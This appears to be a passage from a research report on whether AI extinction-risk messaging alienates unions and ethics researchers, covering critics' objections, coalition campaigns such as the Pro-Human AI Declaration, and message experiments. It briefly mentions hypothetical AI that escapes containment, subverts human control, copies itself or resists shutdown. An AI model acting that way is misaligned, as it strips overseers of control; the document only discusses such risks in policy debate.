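The AI Now Institute's leaders have more recently concentrated on organising. Amba Kak, its co-executive director, says that the institute has focused on government policy but that this will fail unless people build power from below. In comments republished by the institute, she says she wants people to see AI as something that affects "people's material lives, not as this abstract tech thing". Talking about superintelligence would probably not achieve that, and neither would talking about fairness metrics. Kak's colleague Sarah Myers West describes the danger nearly as sweepingly as extinction-risk campaigners do, calling it a "profound social and economic and political reshaping" of people's lives. She attributes this to the power that companies gain by putting AI everywhere.

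### Four objections and the replies to them

These critics and others raise five main objections to extinction-risk framing: it is implausible, it serves AI companies, it is elitist, it leaves affected people without a voice, and it draws attention and money away from present harms. The last objection can be partly checked against the record, so it is discussed separately below.

Some critics find the extinction scenarios implausible. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote in Undark in response to the 2023 extinction statement that he saw "no obvious path" from models that predict the next word or pixel to an AI that forms hostile intentions and escapes containment. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argued that a superintelligence would need people to supply its energy and chips, and that flawed systems of modest intelligence are more likely to cause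 mass deaths. According to *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), any harm a rogue AI could do will come much sooner from a "rogue human" who uses AI.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, answer the point about rogue humans. They argue that preventing human error may require research into catastrophes, to find out which errors matter most, and that people may get only one chance to respond correctly to a superintelligence. They also doubt that people could still use their control over energy and chips once a superintelligence existed. Calo judged the models of 2023, so his argument needs checking against each new generation.

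Rewording cannot remove this objection, because the two sides disagree about the danger itself. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) call the likelihood of an uncontrollable AI one of the root differences between the ethics and safety camps. Other disputes follow from it, including whether people who warn about such an AI are acting in good faith. Campaigners can at least stop quoting personal probabilities of doom, which critics across the spectrum consider subjective and unscientific.

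**Benefits to AI companies.** Calo suggested that AI companies might welcome talk of extinction because discussing a hypothetical threat costs less than repairing bias or compensating for lost jobs, and because a technology that could end humanity sounds like a powerful product. "Doomsaying is great marketing," he wrote. An essay in Scientific American accused corporate labs of using the phrase "existential risk" to direct regulators towards imaginary scenarios. Loi and colleagues add that the risk does not threaten profits, because business continues if AI stays under control, and if it does not, nobody will be left to care about profits.

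Swoboda and colleagues reply that this would be a dangerous strategy for a company, since frightened voters and politicians tend to demand more regulation. They note that the tobacco and energy industries usually played down the risks of their products. They also cite a 2024 complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers, who alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators, which a company trying to spread fear would have little reason to do.

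Both sides can be partly right, because a warning may be sincere and still help the company whose chief executive signs it. Calo thought most of the signatories were genuinely worried. Bristow and colleagues report that some ethics researchers would like safety researchers to admit that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies, whether or not the risk is real. A campaign group would lose little by admitting this. Leaving chief executives off its letters would probably do more, and the group could still say "extinction".

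**Elitism.** Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". Bender, quoted by Bristow and colleagues, argues that rich and powerful people worry about extinction because it is the one AI harm that would reach them too. Other critics point out that many AI safety researchers are highly educated white men from affluent backgrounds, and doubt that these researchers can speak for humanity.

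Mitchell objected to people who ignore current harms, and pointing out that extinction would kill everyone does not excuse them. Migrants, gig workers and benefit claimants do have as much reason as anyone to want extinction prevented, and Bristow and colleagues note that people in many demographic groups take the risk seriously. Bristow and colleagues also describe the safety camp as mainly utilitarian, concerned with the largest number of people, and the ethics camp as giving priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens. A campaigner who also helps with a union's bill on automated dismissal answers Mitchell's complaint better than any argument about utility does.

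**Lack of voice** was the main grievance of the union leaders who commented on the Bletchley letter. It differs from the charge of elitism because unions could be left out even if every safety researcher came from a poor family. The best defence is that governments and companies, not independent campaigners, drew up the summit's guest list. Technical work, such as testing whether a model will help to make a pathogen, also needs specialists. Neither point justifies excluding workers from decisions about which risks governments should tackle first. Changing the message would achieve almost nothing, because the complaint is about who makes the decisions.

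### Did existential risk displace present harms?

Calo accepted that people could in theory attend to both kinds of danger, but argued that money and attention are limited in practice. He took the word "priority" in the 2023 statement as an admission of this.

Swoboda and colleagues break this argument into steps. Its proponents say that talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
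2. It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation.
3. It lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
4. It leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

The argument's conclusion is that real harms get less attention if these things happen. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains that better than talk of existential risk does. As for laws, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills in 2024 on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models.

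They conclude that the claims are "largely unsupported", though they accept that there could be some distraction. For example, a regulator worried about bias might make companies clean their training data, while a regulator worried about extinction might consider that useless. But some measures address both concerns. Jan Brauner and Alan Chan argued in Time that independent audits had already found bias in facial recognition and could also catch systems that subvert human control.

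The paper is better at showing gaps in the distraction argument than at proving the opposite. Newsom's veto shows that safety advocates lost, but they may still have taken up legislators' time. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter. The paper also relies heavily on an earlier analysis by Erich Grunewald for evidence that attention to present harms did not decline.

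That analysis, *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (Grunewald, 2023), looked at the period after the pause letter and the extinction statement put existential risk in the news in spring 2023. Grunewald works in AI governance and places himself closer to the existential-risk camp. His evidence on policy was mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". At Bletchley, however, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, which Grunewald counted as some evidence that current harms were being crowded out. The organisers had said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation.

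Grunewald then used Google search data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics, allowing for overall interest in AI. Most effects were too small to distinguish from zero. A rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies) in searches about existential risk went with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright. Searches for "AI ethics" fell by about 0.1. He admitted that his model surely left out other influences, and "copyright" covers far more than AI.

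Foundations increased their funding for the critics. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. Its grants to DAIR rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023 ten American foundations announced they would spend more than $200 million on addressing AI's present harms.

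These figures make it unlikely that critics of AI lost their audience and their funders within months of the extinction statement. They are weaker evidence about slower effects. Foundations take months to decide on a grant, so some of the August grants were probably already in process before the statement appeared, and Grunewald's data end in December 2023. Interest in every aspect of AI was also growing, so DAIR could have gained followers and grants but still received less than it would have without the headlines about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments test a different part of the distraction hypothesis, because they measured what people worry about rather than what foundations fund.

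### How far apart the two camps are

Existential-risk framing might also make researchers unwilling to work together. Bristow and colleagues list what each camp says about the other. Ethics researchers complain that safety researchers have dismissed bias as a "pet issue" and gloated about their own press coverage. Safety researchers complain that critics call their concerns a fetish or a religion instead of answering them, and some compare work on bias to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. The essay describes these stereotypes to argue against them. It does not count how many people hold them, and it withholds some references to protect individuals, so it shows that the hostility exists but not how common it is.

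Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured collaboration between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 researchers with at least two papers in the set. Overall, 83.1% of co-authorship ties were between researchers in the same camp. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their ties with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers had 68.2% of theirs with other ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than either camp's, probably because it treats ties with authors of mixed work differently.

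The gap between ethics and safety researchers is real but easy to exaggerate. Roytburg and Miller classed 51% of these researchers as mixed because their papers matched keywords from both lists. The safety keywords include "interpretability", "AI robustness" and "validation", so many of the papers counted as safety research may have nothing to do with extinction. Roytburg and Miller also found that a chain of five co-authorships could connect 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each camp, fewer than the 21.5% expected by chance. But it could connect only 15.0% of pairs in which both worked on ethics, so ethics researchers are poorly connected to one another as well as to safety researchers.

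Researchers mostly write papers with colleagues in their own subject and laboratory, so a similar gap may separate many pairs of specialities. The study does not show that the extinction message caused the gap between safety and ethics, or that either field took resources from the other. It found slightly more purely ethics papers (2,959) than purely safety papers (2,874) over the whole period. The separation could still make mistrust last longer, because a researcher who has never worked with anyone in the other camp has nobody to ask whether its members are sincere.

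### Groups that stayed silent

The Bletchley letter doesn't show the views of unions and charities that didn't sign it. Some may have agreed with it but missed the deadline, and others may have welcomed the summit. Organisations also had to accept or reject the whole text. A union that cared only about being included in the summit still signed the sentence about remote risks, so a count of signatures overstates how many organisations objected to the focus on those risks.

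Quiet refusals are even harder to find. If a union's officers dislike the word "extinction" in an invitation from PauseAI and never reply, that is the kind of alienation that matters most to a coalition, but it leaves no public record. Public objections can make alienation look worse than it is, since some of the unions and critics who made them later signed statements alongside extinction-risk campaigners.

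## AI coalitions that formed, and who joined them

In October 2023 the AFL-CIO signed a letter to Rishi Sunak objecting to the focus on "remote" existential risks. In March 2026 the federation's technology institute signed a declaration from the Future of Life Institute, whose pause letter four AI ethics researchers had criticised. Joint campaigns like this one show what groups were willing to do together, but in most of them organisers asked partners to support a text that did not use the word "extinction".

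### Support for California's SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them over "critical harms" such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill's text did not mention extinction.

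Three organisations sponsored California's SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, the youth group Encode, and Economic Security Project Action, which campaigns for guaranteed incomes and against monopolies. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, and the National Organization for Women then urged Governor Newsom to sign it. The actors had little at stake in the bill. They wanted control over digital copies of performers, which was the subject of two other bills Newsom signed the same month. More than a hundred people in film and television also wrote to him, arguing that SB 1047 would protect everyone, not artists in particular.

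OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. Because of this limit, a group that worried mainly about biased hiring software had no particular reason to support the bill, whatever its backers said about extinction. The alliance behind the bill continued after the veto. State Senator Scott Wiener won a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025, and all three sponsors of SB 1047 signed a joint letter to US Senate leaders in September 2026.

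Parents backed a similar bill in New York, the RAISE Act, which makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report large-scale safety incidents. ParentsTogether Action and the Tech Oversight Project, a technology industry watchdog, organised a letter asking Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it. Some of the signatories had lost children to the harms of chatbots and social media, according to *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill*. The signatories called the act "minimalist guardrails", and supported it although it was not designed mainly to prevent those harms.

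### The fight over state AI laws

The largest joint campaign has been defensive. In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local AI laws to a budget bill. This is called pre-emption, because federal law would override state law. The advocacy group Demand Progress sent House leaders a protest letter from more than 140 organisations, which it announced in *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure*. The signatories included the Alphabet Workers Union, whose members work for Google's parent company.

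In a later letter, Demand Progress and its allies listed abuses that pre-emption would permit. The list began with "pocketbook harms" such as decisions on rents, followed by civil rights violations and then "large-scale threats". A tenants' group and a group that feared engineered pandemics could each find its own concern there without having to agree that the other's was more urgent.

The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the AI regulation ban. The petition page *Tell Congress to Oppose an AI Regulation Ban* credits Senators Marsha Blackburn and Maria Cantwell with leading the challenge. Seventeen Republican governors and dozens of state attorneys general had also objected, so the advocacy groups can take only part of the credit.

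In November 2025 Republicans again considered pre-emption of state AI laws, this time as part of the annual defence bill. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) announced that a supermajority of its members had voted to oppose this. It cited only present harms, including faulty facial recognition, deepfakes and chatbots that had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. In June 2026 Demand Progress gathered more than 130 groups to oppose a new bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, including the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), Public Citizen and the Center for Biological Diversity. In July civil-society groups wrote to a House Democratic commission asking for mandatory bias testing, and they also opposed pre-emption.

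The groups kept making this demand together largely because each had a state law that it wanted to keep or hoped to win. A parents' group could defend rules on companion chatbots while a safety group defended SB 53, and they didn't have to agree on what a good federal law would contain. They only had to reject the same clause, which is an even smaller agreement than the kind Sunstein describes. This shows that the camps can share a demand for more than a year, but it hardly tests the extinction message, because no partner had to repeat that message.

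### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which again mentions extinction. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably.

The short preamble gives its reasons in a single sentence, an example of frame bridging. It lists economic obsolescence and loss of power first, then loss of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, then national security risks, and finally human extinction. A union official reads about livelihoods first and can treat extinction as the extreme end of the list. But the preamble still attributes the danger to superintelligence, so it is less relevant to someone whose complaint is about scheduling software already in use.

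The institute's list of early signatories is politically broad. It includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, former Irish president Mary Robinson, and the actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt. But these are individuals, and a retired president, unlike a union's general secretary, has no members who might object to her co-signatories. The list is therefore much better evidence that the message can appeal across political parties than that it can hold organisations together.

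### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Organisations joined through the Future of Life Institute's next project. In January 2026, about 90 people met in New Orleans, and none of them knew who else was coming until they arrived, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Tina Nguyen, The Verge, 2026). They included union representatives, church leaders and conservative academics. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the institute, had invited them after testing the idea at a smaller meeting in Manhattan.

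The meeting page for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* gives the dates as 26 to 28 January. Attending did not commit anyone to signing. The page lists participants from the American Civil Liberties Union, the conservative Heritage Foundation, TechEquity, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and several parents' groups. It also lists participants from PauseAI US and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations to warn that AI could cause human extinction.

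The organisers invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the Future of Life Institute's futures programme, told Nguyen that this was "a very deliberate design choice", because she had seen companies dominate other events through their size and money. The guest list addressed two of the three complaints in the Bletchley letter, since workers' organisations attended and the companies did not. Excluding the companies also removed an obvious reason to call the warnings corporate marketing.

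Participants agreed quickly. Even the least popular position in the declaration won approval from 94% of them, though the institute had chosen whom to ask. Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers could not attend but had already helped draft the text after months of conversations with Tegmark. She found her union's own "common sense guardrails" for AI in schools remarkably similar to the institute's ideas. A partner who helps write a text can remove whatever would embarrass its members, so her signature is weaker evidence that she tolerates other people's framing than it would be if the institute had sent her a finished document.

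#### What the text contains

The declaration appeared on 4 March. It has 33 principles under five headings, which cover human control, concentrated power, the human experience, liberty and corporate accountability. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported 34, probably because a draft repeated the principle on honesty about what AI systems can do.

The word "extinction" does not appear in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. "Superintelligence" appears in only one principle, which repeats the October 2025 demand for a ban and both conditions for lifting it. Other principles would also appeal to people who fear extinction, because they call for off-switches, forbid systems that can copy themselves or resist shutdown, and ask for criminal penalties for executives whose products cause catastrophic harm. The seven principles on human control come first. Most of the other 26 cover topics such as monopolies,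 children's attachment to chatbots, labels on AI-generated content, personal data and legal liability.

The preamble to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* describes a "race to replace" people, first as creators and companions and then in most jobs. It comes closest to discussing extinction when it says that an influential fringe wants to alter or replace humanity itself. In the document version, the Future of Life Institute alone signs the preamble, and the other signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles. A union could therefore sign the declaration without accepting the institute's account of what is wrong.

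These principles resemble the agreements that Stix and Maas recommended to the two camps, but some are looser. For example, "AI must be transparent" does not commit anyone to a particular law. A ban on superintelligence is much more specific, and an organisation that supports only the spirit of the principles could later decline to lobby for such a ban.

#### Who signed

Chase Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, announced the first supporters on the institute's behalf. They included the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, Public Citizen, Progressive Democrats of America and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. PauseAI and ControlAI also signed. The declaration had 908 individual and 313 organisational signatories by November 2026. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later led Microsoft's AI division,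 was among them, so the exclusion of industry from the meeting did not extend to later signatures.

Meredith Whittaker is perhaps the most telling signatory. She is president of the Signal Foundation and co-founded the AI Now Institute. In 2023 she publicly criticised warnings of existential risk as a distraction from harms already happening. Her signature suggests that a critic of the extinction message can work with the people who spread it, at least on a text that doesn't contain it.

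The Future of Life Institute first told The Verge that the AFL-CIO had signed the declaration, but The Verge later corrected its article to say that the signatory was the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate entity. The Tech Institute published its own statement alongside the declaration. The statement supported the spirit of the principles and affirmed the five headings, but did not single out the ban on superintelligence. It also listed eight policies of its own, including stronger bargaining rights, copyright protection and a say for workers in AI research.

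The supplementary statement also warned against accepting that AI adoption is inevitable, and said the technology's limitations must be recognised. An extinction-risk campaigner is more likely to worry that those limitations will soon disappear. People with either view could sign the same page because it did not require them to agree on how long the limitations would last.

Weingarten's reasons were tactical. She told Nguyen that her union could press for child safety by itself, but that lawmakers would feel more pressure from several unions, religious organisations and some allies from the other party. Alan Minsky, who leads Progressive Democrats of America, came closer to the extinction message. He listed the mental-health effects of online life and the unequal distribution of wealth among the threats from AI, and complained that technology executives no longer "even blink" at an existential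 threat to humanity.

Every organisation that signed the declaration knew, or could easily have found out, that the host was famous for warning about extinction. The declaration is therefore good evidence against the strongest version of the alienation claim, which says that campaigners' association with the extinction message is enough to keep partners away, but only weak evidence about whether the same unions would have signed a declaration that opened with human extinction.

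### What followed the declaration

The Future of Life Institute kept adapting its message to its audience. When the declaration came out, Tegmark told reporters that superintelligence "by definition, can replace every human job". ArcaMax reported that at an AFL-CIO conference later in March, he asked people to raise their hands if they wanted AI that made everyone economically obsolete. Benford and Snow would call this amplification, because it emphasises something the audience already values.

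The Future of Life Institute also supported its partners' demands. In April, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute helped to lead a letter from 40 organisations to Congress about protecting workers from employers' use of AI. Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) records that the Future of Life Institute and Oxfam America added their names by 7 May. Critics said this kind of support was missing in 2023, but adding a name required little commitment because Congress had already received the letter.

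The unions kept their own framing. Leaders of many of the biggest American unions met Senator Bernie Sanders in April to denounce "AI oligarchs" and call for an equitable rollout with workers in charge, according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026). This demand fell far short of a ban. Sanders uses both the unions' framing and the extinction-risk framing. At a summit in September he told AI chief executives that if they cared about "the future of humanity" they should stop funding campaigns against candidates who wanted regulation, as reported in Common Dreams' *'F\*ck the Consultants'*.

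The Pro-Human AI Coalition is the organisation most clearly built to last. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, is one of its five co-founders, and his institute sits on its steering committee. The other committee members are Project Liberty, which campaigns for people to control their own data, the Omidyar Network, the research institute Mila and Ergo Impact. None of them is a union or a civil-rights organisation. The coalition's member list includes neither the AFL-CIO Tech Institute nor the American Federation of Teachers.

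The labour groups whose signatures made the declaration newsworthy do not seem to have joined the institute's permanent coalition. Their absence could be a sign of alienation, but they may also see the coalition's work as outside their role. Its projects include designing an alternative set of AI technologies and working with countries other than the United States and China, which a teachers' union might reasonably leave to think tanks.

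#### Election campaigns

Labour and safety advocates have come together in electoral politics. The Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections), launched in June 2026 with support from technology workers and labour unions, according to Blavity. In *Who we are*, the group calls itself a "big tent" for union members worried about jobs, parents worried about children, AI safety researchers and progressives who have long fought corporate power. It says there that its mission is to expose the industry's political donations and elect candidates who will regulate AI, and it does not include extinction in its description of the problem.

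The Guardrails Alliance's main opponent is Leading the Future, an AI-industry-funded super PAC that has raised more than $140 million. In April, The Tech Oversight Project's *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026) called on Democrats to reject the PAC's endorsement. Thirteen other organisations joined the appeal, including children's safety, disability-rights and AI safety groups. The Democrats they named included Representative Jimmy Gomez of California. In October, the alliance named Gomez and two Republicans as candidates it would spend $1.2 million to oppose, according to Maria Curi's *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (2026).

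Advertising against a sitting member of Congress is much riskier than signing a letter, because he may win and hold it against the group. The same day, a similarly named group, Guardrails Action, extended the threat to politicians in general. Its letter said they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulations, according to Ashley Gold (2026), in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*.

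After the midterm elections, more than 50 organisations asked Democratic leaders to keep allies of the technology industry from chairing important committees. Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* reports that Demand Progress and the Tech Oversight Project led the effort with two groups that work on AI safety, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation. The groups wanted chairs who would pass binding rules, oppose pre-emption and refuse money from the industry's super PACs. By then, several of these organisations had worked together on at least three campaigns in a year, more than is usual for an event coalition.

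### Friction over partners and demands

Some strains in these alliances had little to do with extinction. Humans First, the advocacy group that employs Alex McCoy, recruits from both left and right. More than 60 Trump loyalists signed its letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful new models before release. But the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that effective altruists had helped start the group, and that some Trump allies wondered if it was a front for wealthy donors.

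On the left, Spitfire News questioned whether progressives should work with the group's conservative allies. A Humans First organiser had praised Senator Blackburn's AI policy. Blackburn also co-sponsored an online-safety bill and, according to the newsletter, heavily implied that its purpose was to keep children from reading about being transgender. Widening the coalition to include such allies gives LGBTQ organisations a new reason to avoid it, even if its leaflets never mention superintelligence.

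Specific demands also cause friction. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez support a moratorium on building data centres. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reports that the president of the AFL-CIO's Massachusetts branch and other leaders made clear at the federation's convention in June that they did not. The same leaders complained that politicians were doing too little about AI, and would welcome a tougher law as long as it did not put construction workers out of work.

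In 2025 other critics, including the AI Now Institute, launched their own coalition, the People's AI Action, in response to the Trump administration's AI plan. They argued that AI was "already harming workers, consumers, and communities". The institute named the administration and the technology companies as its opponents. Its separate campaign was not necessarily a rejection of extinction-risk campaigners, since the institute may simply have had different priorities.

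### Protests, data centres and the attack on Altman's house

Local campaigns against data centres achieved far more in 2025 and early 2026 than PauseAI's 300-person protest in London. The Guardrails Alliance says that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025, and that developers cancelled a record 20 in the first quarter of 2026. These figures need checking because the alliance wants to show that the public is winning, and some of the delayed projects may still go ahead.

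Framing cannot explain all of the difference. Residents can see the site of a data centre and worry about their own water and electricity bills. A local council can also refuse the data centre a permit, whereas no equivalent body can easily stop a company from training a model. Campaigning about water would not by itself give PauseAI such a body to petition.

A campaign with a large local following does not always build a broad coalition. The campaign against data centres has divided the unions, with nurses and electricians on opposite sides. PauseAI's demand about frontier models attracts fewer people but threatens fewer union jobs in the short run.

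Coalition partners made no obvious public retreat in the weeks after someone attacked Sam Altman's house in San Francisco in April 2026. The attack could have driven them away from anyone who describes AI companies as a threat to human survival, because unions would not want reporters asking whether their allies encourage violence. Axios reported that union leaders were escalating their language against the industry in mid-April, and the Future of Life Institute had joined the workers' letter by early May. The number of organisations behind the declaration later passed 300.

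A few signatories could have left without lowering that total, since new signatures would more than replace them. Organisations might also have quietly become more careful about which protests they attended. The public record rules out a widespread departure of partners, but some may have privately lost trust.

### How much a signature proves

Signing a statement takes an organisation little effort and doesn't commit it to further work, so the Guardrails Alliance's advertising is better evidence of commitment than additional signatures would be. The people who join are also self-selected. Those who travelled to a secret meeting in New Orleans were already willing to work with strangers on AI, so their near-unanimous votes don't show what unions that didn't attend would support.

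Comparing one campaign with the next is also difficult, because the wording was never the only thing that changed.

| Text | Place of extinction | Main signatories | What else was different |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on AI Risk*, May 2023 | The whole subject | AI experts and executives | AI companies' leaders took part |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | Last in a list of dangers | Public figures | The demand was a ban |
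| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Absent | Individuals and civil-society groups | Partners helped to write it, and the host was spending up to $8 million on advertising |
| Letter to Senate leaders, September 2026 | Named as a plausible risk | Policy and consumer groups | Serious AI incidents had occurred that summer |

The unions may have joined because extinction was removed, as the first three rows alone suggest, but they could equally have joined because the companies were gone, because someone asked them, or because AI had begun to threaten their members' jobs.

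The coalition in the last row used existential-risk language and still included groups from outside AI safety. In September 2026, 20 organisations asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards and independent audits, writing that advanced AI posed catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity. The signatories included the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, Common Cause, Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, the Institute for Family Studies and Public Citizen. In an earlier statement reported by Public Citizen, its executive vice president, Lisa Gilbert, called AI "an existential threat to consumers, workers, and our democracy". She used the word more loosely there than the coalition did, since a risk to humanity is harder to read as a figure of speech.

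So established consumer and child-safety groups will sign a warning about extinction when recent events make it more believable and it comes with a demand they support. No union signed the letter. SEIU had joined Demand Progress's campaign against pre-emption in June, but it may have objected to the letter's wording, cared more about its members' workplaces than about frontier models, or never received the draft.

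## Experiments and surveys on how people respond to the messages

Who signs a campaign's statement can depend on who was invited, the timing and the demands as well as the wording. Experiments can come closer to isolating the effect of wording, because researchers can show people different messages while holding the rest constant. Three studies have compared messages about AI in roughly this way. All three sampled the general public, so they are better evidence of how a union's members might react than of what its officers would decide.

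### Extinction headlines and concern about present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction hypothesis on 10,800 individuals in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first sampled 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about AI's immediate dangers, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those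 outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be if they happened.

The table compares people who read the existential-risk headlines with the control group. Researchers usually treat a difference as more than chance when its adjusted P value is below 0.05. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few would look significant by chance.

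| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
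| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms are also positive, although only the Study 1 estimate passes the threshold. If anything, reading about extinction made people slightly more worried about the harms that unions and rights groups campaign on.

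The exception is Study 2's fall of 0.42 in how serious people thought immediate harms would be. Its adjusted P value of 0.051 is too close to the significance threshold to treat the result as no effect. But Study 3, which repeated the question with a larger sample, found a small rise. Its coefficient and unadjusted P value of 0.45 imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is compatible with a slight fall but not with one of 0.42. However, Study 3 included no Britons, so it could not have detected a fall that happened only in Britain.

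The impact ratings in Study 3 are hard to interpret. Participants rated the impact of existential harms about as highly as that of immediate harms and of AI's benefits, but few people would say on reflection that human extinction matters about as much as biased software. Some participants may have rated everything near the top of the scale, or given a lower rating to an outcome they thought would never happen. The questions about capability and likelihood are easier to interpret, and on both, participants rated existential harms well below immediate ones.

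Five headlines are also limited exposure. By February 2024 the control group had already been through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, so the experiments measured the effect of a little more coverage on people who had already seen a lot of it, and cannot show the effect of years of coverage.

Hoes and Gilardi did not set out to study whether extinction warnings alienate people, which is the main limit on what their experiments show about coalitions. The ratings they report are of AI's risks and benefits, not of the people who issue the warnings. The experiments do weaken one reason a union might resent those people, the belief that each mention of extinction makes the public care less about layoffs.

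### The finite pool of worry

The distraction hypothesis reflects a more general idea from psychology, the "finite pool of worry". According to this idea, people have a limited capacity for concern, so when one danger worries them more, others worry them less. If this were true, extinction-risk campaigners and unions would be competing for the same concern, even if they treated each other well.

Evensen and colleagues (2021) used the pandemic to test whether a new and immediate worry reduces concern about climate change. In *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, they surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little evidence that concern about climate change had diminished.

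Weaker but more recent evidence comes from people who already care a great deal about a cause, as the staff and activists of a potential partner usually do. CAST's *How the People's Emergency Briefing turns environmental concern into civic action* (2026) evaluated community screenings of a 50-minute British film about the climate and nature crises. The share of attendees who were extremely worried rose from 68% to 83% for climate change and from 68% to 80% for the loss of nature. The film dealt with both subjects together and tied them to food prices, health and energy bills, so viewers did not have to choose between them. The audience had also chosen to come, and there was no comparison group. Still, even people who were already very worried seem to have been able to become more worried about both subjects at once.

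Even so, people can't prioritise everything. Someone can worry equally about climate change, layoffs and superintelligence but have only one free evening a week. Rating scales don't capture this conflict because a participant can give every danger a ten. Rankings would be a stricter test, and Hoes and Gilardi collected some in their first two studies, but their main analysis uses the ratings.

### What best-worst scaling can and cannot show

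*From Catastrophic to Concrete* surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025, using a method that forced them to choose. The survey covered 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

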